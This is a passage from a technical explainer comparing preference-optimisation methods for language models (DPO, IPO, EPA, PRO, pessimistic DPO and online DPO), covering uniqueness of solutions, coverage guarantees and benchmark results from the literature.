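| DPO | infinite | infinite | 1.10 | 59,000 |
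| DPO with 10% smoothing | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 148 | 0.25 | 12 |

Hong and colleagues found that IPO did much worse than DPO on one benchmark, with a win rate of 13.0% compared with 17.4% for DPO. This is a weak test of IPO because they fixed $\beta$ at 0.01 for every method, and the same $\beta$ has very different effects in the three losses.

A constant target can also shrink the gap between two responses when new data favours the one already ahead. Suppose that A beat B and B beat C. IPO then places A two target margins above C. Fisch and colleagues show that if A also beat C, IPO reduces this gap to 4/3 of a target margin, although the new result should increase confidence that A is better. Label smoothing at 10% has the same effect, shrinking the gap from 4.39 to 3.27.

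### IPO still leaves C undetermined

The expected IPO loss provably has exactly one minimiser, the policy $\pi^*$ above, if the sampler and the reference policy both give every response nonzero probability. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same assumption when it rewrites IPO as a convex problem with an explicit solution. The minimiser is unique because the squared loss is strictly convex in the margins. When the sampler can draw every pair, the margins determine every log-ratio up to a shared constant, and that constant is fixed because probabilities sum to 1.

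DPO also has a unique solution when the sampler covers everything and no preference is completely one-sided. IPO still needs the coverage but allows one-sided preferences. If A always beats B, nobody compares C and $\tau = 0.5$, the IPO loss is zero whenever A is $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as B. Probabilities of (0.585, 0.215, 0.2) and (0.007, 0.003, 0.99) for A, B and C both satisfy this. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also argues that IPO controls the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair but does not keep either one close to its reference value.

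A loss that depends only on the margins within pairs cannot determine C. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a family of such offline losses without assuming Bradley-Terry, so dropping that assumption is not enough to restore a unique solution. Either the loss needs a term that covers the other responses, or the data need to include them (see "Does it matter which model wrote the responses being compared?").

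### Adding a term for the other responses

The simplest such term is a supervised loss on the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO) in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. With one comparison in which A beat B, the supervised term $-\log \pi(A)$ rules out policies that move probability to C, and the combined loss is lowest in the limit where the policy always answers A. This fixes C's probability at zero, but the margin between A and B is still unbounded. If A wins three votes out of four and $\beta = 1$, the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.75, 0.25, 0). C gets no probability because nobody judged it, which is a sensible precaution if C is nonsense but means losing a good response if it isn't.

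Liu and colleagues arrive at this loss by considering an adversary. They look for the policy that does best when an opponent picks the reward model, and the opponent must trade off fitting the comparisons against giving the policy a low expected reward. Under certain conditions, one can swap the order of the two choices and use DPO's substitution to turn the problem into the DPO loss plus an imitation loss. They prove that the resulting policy's shortfall in true reward, compared with any chosen rival policy, is at most on the order of

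$$C_{\text{coverage}}^2\sqrt{\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures the complexity of the reward class and $C_{\text{coverage}}$ measures how well the data cover the rival's responses. The guarantee requires good coverage of the rival policy rather than of every possible response. It bounds how bad the policy can be, which is more useful than uniqueness.

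Liu and colleagues added the supervised loss to the DPO recipes behind two Zephyr chat models. They report that this made the probability of preferred responses fall less, and that the resulting models consistently scored higher than models trained with DPO alone on two standard benchmarks.

The responses to imitate can also come from the reference policy. Apart from a constant, the extra term is then the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference policy's responses rather than the trained policy's. Fisch and colleagues call DPO with this penalty *pessimistic DPO*. With a weight of $\gamma = 0.1$ and one comparison in which A beat B, its solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.770, 0.030 and 0.200. The margin is finite, and C keeps exactly its reference probability.

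With finitely many responses, each with its own logit, this penalty gives a unique solution on any dataset. This is because the DPO loss is convex in the logits, and the penalty is strictly convex except when all logits shift together, which doesn't change the probabilities. The penalty also becomes infinite if any probability goes to zero. With a real language model, developers must estimate the penalty from samples. If they use only the responses in the preference data, it no longer keeps C's probability from going to zero, and becomes a supervised loss on both winners and losers.

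Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, avoid sampling. They show that the expected DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\big\|\, \sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2))\big)\Big].$$

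Here $s(y)$ is the response's average win rate minus one half, and the KL term compares two coin flips with the probabilities shown. Only the first term uses the labels, so the second, which pulls every pair back towards equal implicit rewards, could cover every response. Standard DPO computes the second term only for the responses in the data, which is why C can drift.

Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, groups all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. This adds almost no computation. They prove that a solution exists when the second term has a large enough weight. One version of PRO is equivalent to running DPO with made-up votes in which every labelled response ties with the hyper response. It works because these ties connect all the nodes of the comparison graph in both directions, so Ford's condition holds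 even if A won every real comparison.

The next table gives the solution of each loss when A beat B once and $\beta = 1$. In the table, $c$ stands for C's probability where the loss does not determine it.

| Loss | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| DPO | $1-c$, 0, $c$ (in the limit) |
| DPO with 10% smoothing | $0.9(1-c)$, $0.1(1-c)$, $c$ |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.5$ | $0.73(1-c)$, $0.27(1-c)$, $c$ |
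| DPO with supervised loss | 1, 0, 0 (in the limit) |
| Pessimistic DPO, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.770, 0.030, 0.200 |
| PRO, half of the weight on labelled responses | 0.609, 0.212, 0.180 |

PRO would not have a unique solution with more than one unlabelled response, because it fixes their total probability but not how it is divided among them. Guo and colleagues accept this, arguing that most unseen responses start out extremely improbable and that the fixed total limits how probable any of them can become.

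PRO and DPO were compared by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, and the results are each method's best over a range of $\beta$. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-controlled win rate was 20.2% for the pairwise version of PRO and 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2, though two other methods outside the DPO family scored about 26. A separate experiment discarded 99% of the responses that people had marked as desirable. PRO still performed poorly when $\beta$ was raised by a factor of 10 or 100, but raising the weight on its second term, a direct penalty, from 2.5 to 17.5 increased its win rate from 5.6% to 57.2%.

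### Hong and colleagues' energy-based model

Hong and colleagues replace the model of choice itself. Bradley-Terry describes a choice between two responses, while their *energy-based model* gives the probability that people prefer a response to all others:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp r(x,y')}.$$

The sum covers every possible response. To keep it finite, the paper assumes that only finitely many responses have any chance of being the favourite and that the rewards of all the others tend to minus infinity.

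To prove the uniqueness theorem, let $q_\theta$ be the same formula with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r$. Fitting the model minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is lowest only when $q_\theta = p$. Taking logarithms shows that $\hat r_\theta$ equals $r$ plus a constant for each prompt, which is the condition for the RLHF optimum. In the worked example with rewards of 2.197, 1.099 and 0, the probabilities of being the favourite are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. Matching them gives the same policy as RLHF, (0.72, 0.24, 0.04).

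No one can compute a sum over all responses, so Hong and colleagues propose an approximation called energy preference alignment (EPA). It contrasts the winner with the loser, which they call a strong negative, and with responses to other prompts in the same training batch, the weak negatives:

$$-\log\frac{\exp \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{\exp \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) + \exp \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \sum_j \exp \hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}.$$

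Without the weak negatives, this is the DPO loss. The extra terms train the model to treat an answer to a different question as a bad answer, which the DPO loss does not require.

### Does the uniqueness survive on real data?

The theorem assumes that we know the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ or have unlimited samples from them. Suppose instead that four people each choose the best of A, B and C, with three choosing A and one choosing B. The best fit is then (0.75, 0.25, 0), which requires a reward of minus infinity for C. Nearly every possible response to a real prompt is, like C, never chosen in the data. The energy-based model therefore has infinite rewards on a finite sample, as Bradley-Terry does with one-sided data.

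The EPA loss does not have a unique minimiser either. Hong and colleagues' argument against DPO also applies to EPA if some response never appears as a winner, loser or weak negative. Mismatched responses add some nodes to the graph, but nearly all possible responses remain outside it. The margins are also unbounded when each response has its own logit, since the loss keeps falling as the winner's logit rises relative to the others.

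The sampling assumption causes another problem. Positive examples should appear in proportion to how often people would choose them over everything else, but the winners in a dataset have beaten only one response, or a few. In the worked example, the winners of randomly chosen pairs would be A, B and C with probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, instead of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. A perfect fit to these winners gives a reward gap of 0.50 between A and B instead of 1.10, and a policy of (0.58, 0.35, 0.06). Hong and colleagues reply that a preferred response also beats infinitely many arbitrary strings of tokens, so the error should be small. This argument applies to separating good answers from gibberish, but the policy also depends on the gaps between good answers.

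Hong and colleagues prove that the estimation error goes to zero as the numbers of positive and negative samples approach infinity, if the negatives come from a suitable random disturbance of the positives. They do not show that responses to other prompts meet this condition. The preprint's abstract includes the claim of vanishing error, but the abstract in the ICML 2025 proceedings describes EPA only as a simple and scalable adaptation of an existing objective.

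### Do EPA's gains come from uniqueness?

Hong and colleagues tested EPA on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, using UltraFeedback as the training data. They trained each method for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The preprint reports these results, among others:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
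|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.16% | 6.44 |
| DPO | 17.43% | 7.55 |
| Two weak negatives, no strong negative | 9.37% | 6.57 |
| EPA, one weak negative | 21.14% | 7.29 |
| EPA, two weak negatives | 19.20% | 7.71 |
| EPA, six weak negatives | 16.63% | 7.57 |
| DPO with an added margin | 22.33% | 7.67 |
| EPA with an added margin | 23.00% | 7.68 |

The main version of EPA, which uses two weak negatives, beat DPO by 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval. The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points if every comparison is treated as a win or loss. DPO's MT-Bench score dropped quickly after the first epoch, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second. Across seven values of $\beta$, EPA usually got more reward than DPO when the policy had moved far from the reference, but the two were indistinguishable when it stayed close.

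Adding weak negatives did not consistently improve EPA's results, although it should have if EPA worked by approximating the unique solution. Going from two to six lowered the win rate below DPO's. With three strong negatives per winner, going from two weak negatives to eight raised the win rate from 22.0% to 24.5% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.58 to 7.19.

The result for DPO with an added margin is even harder to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' explanation. This version adds a constant to the loser's implicit reward, so the winner needs a larger lead. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it leaves uncompared responses as undetermined as before. Yet adding the margin gained 4.9 points over DPO, more than twice EPA's gain. Hong and colleagues suggest that the margin loosely imitates having several strong negatives. Another possibility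 is that both changes only alter how strongly the model trains on each pair. EPA with the margin had the best win rate in the table, but it was only 0.7 points above DPO with the same margin.

EPA also needs more computation and memory than DPO. With two weak negatives, the model must evaluate four responses per prompt instead of two. Hong and colleagues call this inefficiency a major handicap.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

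Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model but not reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the comparisons, then adjust the policy until the difference between its implicit rewards matches the difference between the reward model's scores:

$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The reward model can score all the responses once before training, so training the policy is almost the same as in DPO. IPO corresponds to a crude reward that gives every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0.

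The scores are finite, so the target margins are too. But C remains undetermined if developers reuse the original preference pairs. The pairs used for distillation need no human labels, so developers could add pairs that include C. The solution would then depend on the reward model's score for C, which may be wrong.

Fisch and colleagues deal with that uncertainty by taking a set of plausible reward models and training the policy to do well, relative to the reference policy, under whichever model is worst for it. Suppose every model in the set scores A $\log 3$ above B, but their scores for C range from −5 to 5. The policy does badly if it makes C more common and C's score is −5, or if it makes C rarer and the score is 5. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which leaves C at its reference probability.

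Fisch and colleagues state that the pessimistic solution is the optimal policy for one member of the set, and that it has the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference of all the members' optimal policies. This is correct if the set also contains the averages of its members. If the set contained only the models that score C at −5 and 5, the best pessimistic policy would still be (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is not optimal for either model. In practice, Fisch and colleagues add the forward KL penalty to the distillation loss.

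The experiments tested these methods on models trained to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward model as the ground truth. The 30,000 pairs were chosen so that the longer summary won in anywhere from 20% to 80% of them, which created a misleading link between length and quality. The parameter $\beta$ was tuned separately for DPO and its variants, and $\tau$ for IPO.

When longer summaries won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO. The best was usually an ensemble of five reward models trained on data with different length biases. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO, which adds the forward KL penalty without a reward model, had no advantage over distillation. This is evidence against uniqueness as the main cause of the improvement, because pessimistic DPO, unlike plain distillation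 on the original pairs, has a unique solution in the simple case.

The ensemble's success also depended on knowing which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward-model run gave no improvement. On a dataset of helpful dialogues without an artificial bias, the length-varied ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

### Changing the divergence

Another option is to change how the penalty grows. Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Adding a chi-squared penalty, which is half the reference policy's average of $(z-1)^2$, to the KL penalty changes the implicit reward from $\beta\log z$ to

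$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one half. With $\beta = 1$, its implicit reward is about 13 under the KL penalty alone, but about 500,000 with the chi-squared penalty added. If developers believe that true rewards differ by no more than, say, 20, the new formula rules out such a jump, while the old one allows it.

Chi-squared regularisation limits the damage from a mistaken reward, provided that developers also keep the implicit rewards within a plausible range, but it does not make the solution unique. If A beats B three times out of four, for any probability of C there is still one way to divide the remaining probability between A and B that minimises the loss.

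### A recent method that penalises the reference model's own answer

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) also adds a response from outside the preference pair to the loss. For each prompt, the reference model generates this response by always choosing the most probable next token. The method, DPOP, lowers the response's probability, but only while the policy gives the losing response a higher probability than the winning one. Pessimistic DPO does almost the opposite, since it penalises the policy for making the reference model's usual answers less probable.

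DPOP does not restore uniqueness, because its extra penalty switches off once the winner is more probable than the loser, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. DPOP still raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 41.8% to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B-IT. These results probably overstate the gain, because they come from the best settings in a search that ranked settings by their scores on the same benchmark. For Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.5%, slightly below the 44.0% of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model.

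## Does it matter which model wrote the responses being compared?

Yes, DPO usually works better when the responses come from the model it is training or a recent copy of it. In a 2025 comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO with fresh responses roughly matched a reinforcement-learning method, while DPO with a fixed set of responses made about half as much improvement. Some of the apparent difference between RLHF and DPO therefore comes from the data. Fresh responses take more work to collect, because the model has to write them during training and a person or another model has to judge them.

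### Separating the loss from the data

RLHF and ordinary DPO use different losses and train the policy on different responses. RLHF uses *on-policy* data, which the current policy generates during training, while ordinary DPO uses *offline* data, which developers collect before training. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to on-policy data, so comparing it with offline DPO isolates the effect of the data, and comparing it with RLHF isolates the effect of the loss.

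On-policy responses do not necessarily bring new human judgements, because RLHF's reward model has usually learned from the same comparisons that DPO would use. This differs from a video game, where every new attempt receives a true score. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that on-policy training therefore has no obvious advantage.

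### Which responses must the data cover?

One possible advantage of on-policy training is that it needs less coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. They define *global coverage* as the existence of a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{, prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

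A policy could put all its probability on one response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least 1 divided by the reference probability of the least likely response. In the toy case, the reference policy gives response C a probability of 0.2, so $C_{\text{glo}} = 5$. For a language model, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be at least about $10^{30}$.

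Suppose a DPO policy's implicit reward has a small average squared error, $\varepsilon$, on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues prove that the policy's penalised objective then falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. An error that is small on average can still be large on a rare response, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ measures how much the policy could magnify that error by making the response common.

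They also prove that without global coverage, a policy can meet the accuracy condition and still have an objective of minus infinity. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C, and that A and B are equally good. The policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) has exactly the right margin between A and B, but its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. With a real language model as the reference, the divergence would be finite because the model gives every response some probability. If the reference probability of C were $10^{-30}$, the divergence would be about 6.6. Like the uniqueness results, this proof shows which policies are consistent with the data but doesn't predict which one training will reach.

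### How far RLHF can raise a response's probability

RLHF has a similar guarantee with a weaker condition. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the data need to cover only policies within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference.

The reason lies in the formula for the best policy in the second stage. Dividing it by the reference probability gives

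$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The numerator is at most $\exp(R'/\beta)$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the reference policy's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, and no term in that average is below $\exp(-R'/\beta)$, so $Z(x)$ cannot be below it either. Hence

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le \frac{\exp(R'/\beta)}{\exp(-R'/\beta)} = \exp\left(\frac{2R'}{\beta}\right).$$

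Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's responses gives the bound of $2R'/\beta$ on the KL divergence. The bound on the ratio is stronger because it holds for every response separately, whereas a small KL divergence alone would allow a policy to make a few rare responses much more probable.

With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, RLHF can make a response at most 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is about 490 million times, so a response with a reference probability of one in a trillion would still be rare, with a probability of at most 0.0005. But with $\beta = 0.01$, which some developers use, the limit is about $10^{87}$ times, which is too large to be of much practical value.

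A DPO policy has no comparable limit, because its implicit reward can take any value. This difference comes from the bounded scores rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model's score for C could grow without limit, but they argue that bounded scores are a realistic assumption because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if restricted to policies within the same KL divergence.

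They turned this idea into a method called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset, but the policy also writes new responses, which are used only to estimate the KL penalty and need no labels. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 gave HyPO a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence was also lower, at 49 compared with 69. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, so better control of the KL divergence probably explains only part of RLHF's advantage.

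The preference data also needs to cover fewer responses when responses share features. In a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, Song and colleagues used preference pairs from only the first 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning correctly made the best response more probable, although it was not among those 50. The 50 responses were varied enough to show how much each feature contributed to the reward.

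### Why the DPO loss loses track of the KL penalty

As the PRO method's rewriting of the loss showed, DPO penalises departures from the reference policy only on the pairs in the dataset. For one pair, let $\rho$ be the margin in implicit reward divided by $\beta$. While $\beta\rho$ is small, the loss is approximately

$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

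The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the last term is the penalty. *Generalized Preference Optimization* derives the same expansion for a whole family of offline losses and compares the last term with the KL divergence. If the pairs were sampled from the current policy and held fixed during differentiation, the average of $\rho^2$ would have the same gradient as the KL divergence, up to a constant factor. With offline pairs, the two gradients can differ by more than a constant factor.

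In the toy case, the policies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.0075, 0.0025, 0.99) both have $\rho = \log 3$ for the pair A and B. Their squared penalty is therefore the same, about 1.21, although the second policy has about fifteen times the KL divergence of the first.

The paper also tracked the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training summarisation models with a squared loss. The two rose together as long as the policy stayed near the reference, but with a small $\beta$ the policy moved further away and the relationship broke down. Even where they moved together, the divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 while the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3, so a small change in the penalty could go with a much larger change in the divergence.

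### A controlled comparison from 2024

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training in an experiment where only the data differed. Both used the IPO loss, on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters provided the labels in place of humans. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. For online training, a smaller preference model was trained on the same labels and then labelled pairs of responses that the policy generated during training.

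Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and usually a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Tuning cannot explain the advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. They then tested five explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on the shuffled data from an online run | Little improvement, except on the chat dataset |
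| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Policies judge pairs less accurately than preference models do | Compare accuracy with win rate | Policies were less accurate, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
| The pairwise loss is at fault | Imitate the winner of each pair instead | The gap remained, except on the chat dataset |
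| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly but did not close |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Replaying an online run's data in the original order reproduces the run, because the same data lead to the same updates. Shuffling the data kept every response and label but removed most of online training's advantage, so the dataset's overall coverage cannot fully explain that advantage. This does not contradict the coverage theorems, which concern policies that already fit the data well and do not address training order. When the policy only imitated the winning responses, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so order seems to matter more for pairwise losses.

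In the accuracy test, offline policies correctly ranked 60–70% of the response pairs in the original dataset. Online policies correctly ranked fewer than half, but they wrote better responses. Being better at ranking existing responses evidently doesn't make a policy better at writing its own.

Keeping the data close to the policy at the start of training did help. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs in which both responses came from later, stronger policies. Moderate shuffling also did no harm, which suggests the responses can be slightly out of date.

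The main experiments used T5 models with 770 million parameters, which are small and old by current standards. A model, rather than people, determined which responses counted as good. The experiments were careful but covered one setting. Later work with online DPO has tested the same idea on larger chat models.

### How online DPO works

Online DPO repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
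2. A person, a reward model or another model judges them. If a reward model gives scores, the highest-scoring response usually becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
3. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the ordinary DPO loss for these pairs, without differentiating through the sampling.
4. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch.

Developers can keep the reference policy frozen or periodically replace it with a recent copy of the policy. In *iterative DPO*, the model writes new responses only after a full pass through the prompts.

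Online DPO addresses the main weakness of the toy case, where nobody had judged C. If C has a probability of 0.2, 32% of random pairs contain C and one other response. If C's probability rose to 0.6, that share would rise to 48%. If C were bad, it would then lose many comparisons, and training would lower its probability. But if the policy almost always gave the same answer, nearly every pair would contain two copies of it and provide no training signal. Like PPO, online DPO can also miss good responses that the policy almost never writes.

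### Choosing which responses to compare

Sampling both responses from the current policy is not always the most efficient choice. For each pair, let $\Delta^*$ be the true difference in reward and $\hat\Delta$ the difference in implicit reward. Averaged over the possible labels, the DPO gradient is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta)$, the error in the predicted preference probability. The gradient of the RLHF objective is proportional to $\Delta^* - \hat\Delta$, averaged over pairs from the current policy. When the two differences are close,

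$$\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta) \approx \sigma'(\hat\Delta)\,(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta), \qquad \sigma'(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{\hat\Delta} + e^{-\hat\Delta}}.$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25 when $\hat\Delta = 0$ but only 0.045 when $\hat\Delta = 3$. DPO therefore corrects errors slowly on pairs where the predicted preference is already strong. A sampler can compensate by drawing such pairs more often, in proportion to $2 + e^{\hat\Delta} + e^{-\hat\Delta}$.

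Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse samplers of this kind for a finite set of responses with a separate logit for each. If both responses in each pair are sampled uniformly and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest error in any reward difference after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$, or about 0.005 after ten steps. They prove that uniform sampling cannot do fundamentally better than shrinking the error by a constant factor each step.

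Their alternative mixes uniform pairs with contrasting pairs, where one response comes from a distribution that favours high implicit rewards and the other from one that favours low ones. The mixture produces exactly the weighting above, and the error then shrinks quadratically, which means that once it is small, each step roughly squares it. An error of 0.1 might fall to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. These rates assume exact gradients. With noisy gradients, Shi, Zhou and Du prove only that the error falls at a linear rate until it reaches the scale of the noise.

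The analysis puts both ordinary offline DPO and on-policy DPO in the same category as uniform sampling, so the faster rate cannot explain why on-policy data help. It suggests that choosing more informative pairs would bring a further improvement. The reported gains over ordinary DPO in language model experiments are 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, apply the same correction to pairs from the current policy, which brings the DPO gradient close to that of the RLHF objective. They define two variants of the policy:

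$$\pi^+ \propto \pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The first variant, $\pi^+$, goes further in the direction that training has taken, and the second, $\pi^-$, moves back towards the reference. Some pairs contain one response from each variant, and the rest contain two from the current policy. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, suppose the policy has reached (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Then $\pi^+$ is (0.75, 0.083, 0.167) and $\pi^-$ is the reference policy, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The sampler would draw one response from each variant 55% of the time.

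Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that, with this sampler and a matching weight for each prompt, a step that lowers the DPO loss also raises the true penalised objective, apart from a second-order error. The error comes from replacing the curved logistic function with a straight line, so it grows with the gap between $\Delta^*$ and $\hat\Delta$, and hence with the scale of the rewards. At the start of training, when $\hat\Delta$ is zero, the corrected DPO gradient counts a true difference of 0.5 as 0.49, a difference of 3 as 1.8 and a difference of 10 as 2.0. The direction for each pair is still right, but pairs with very large differences in quality count for much less than they would in RLHF.

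The practical version of the sampler leaves out some details of the theoretical version. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model in place of human labellers, it reduced the labelling and computation needed for iterative DPO by more than 40%. The same reward model also scored the results, so the saving has not yet been shown with human judges.

### Offline, semi-online and online training side by side

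Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Online DPO updates that model after every training step, semi-online DPO updates it every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and offline DPO never updates it. They compared these with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses each response's score minus the group average as its advantage.

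All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses to general instructions. The first two results columns show accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, and the last two show results on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
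|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model by 44% to 56% as much as online DPO did. With fresh data, online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on three of the four benchmarks, and about three quarters of it on Arena-Hard. Online DPO and GRPO differed by no more than the margin of error in mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks.

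The offline baseline was fairly strong because its responses came from the starting model rather than an unrelated one. In mathematics, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference policy, while the offline run kept it frozen, so the data was not the only difference between them. All the chat runs kept the reference policy frozen, so their larger gap is better evidence for the value of fresh responses.

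Lanchantin and colleagues also tried training on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect answer, combining this with the GRPO loss, and adding a supervised loss on the winners, but none of these changes clearly helped in mathematics. According to them, the supervised loss did not help because winning responses did not become much less probable during training, so on-policy data may have already prevented the displacement that this loss is meant to correct.

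Online training also had problems. In mathematics, the policy's choice of tokens became much less varied, and responses could collapse to a very short length when the reference policy stayed frozen. In the chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. The study used a single starting model and no human labels, so it compares ways of optimising a given score and cannot show how well either method follows what people want. In some cases, online DPO cannot catch up with RLHF ("When does a separate reward model help or hurt?").

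### What fresh responses cost

Generating text during training is slow. HyPO needs new responses but no labels for them. Song and colleagues report that one pass through a chat dataset on eight A100 processors took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues set aside 8 processors for generating and scoring responses, in addition to 32 for training.

Semi-online DPO reduces the delay. If the model that writes the responses is updated only every 10 steps, it can write the responses for all 10 batches in parallel while training continues. The time saved depends on the system, and the study does not measure it. The results above suggest that the loss in quality can be small, but updating every 100 steps, which worked in mathematics, was unstable in the chat experiments, where 32 steps already used every prompt once. Online DPO also needs less memory per training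 step than GRPO, because it trains on two responses per prompt rather than a whole group, and GRPO worked best here with groups of eight.

Human labels are harder to speed up. An offline dataset can be reused for many training runs, but each new on-policy pair needs a new judgement, and training has to wait for it. Most online DPO experiments avoid this by using a reward model or another language model as the judge. This gives up one of DPO's original attractions, which was that it needed no separate reward model.

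## When does a separate reward model help or hurt?

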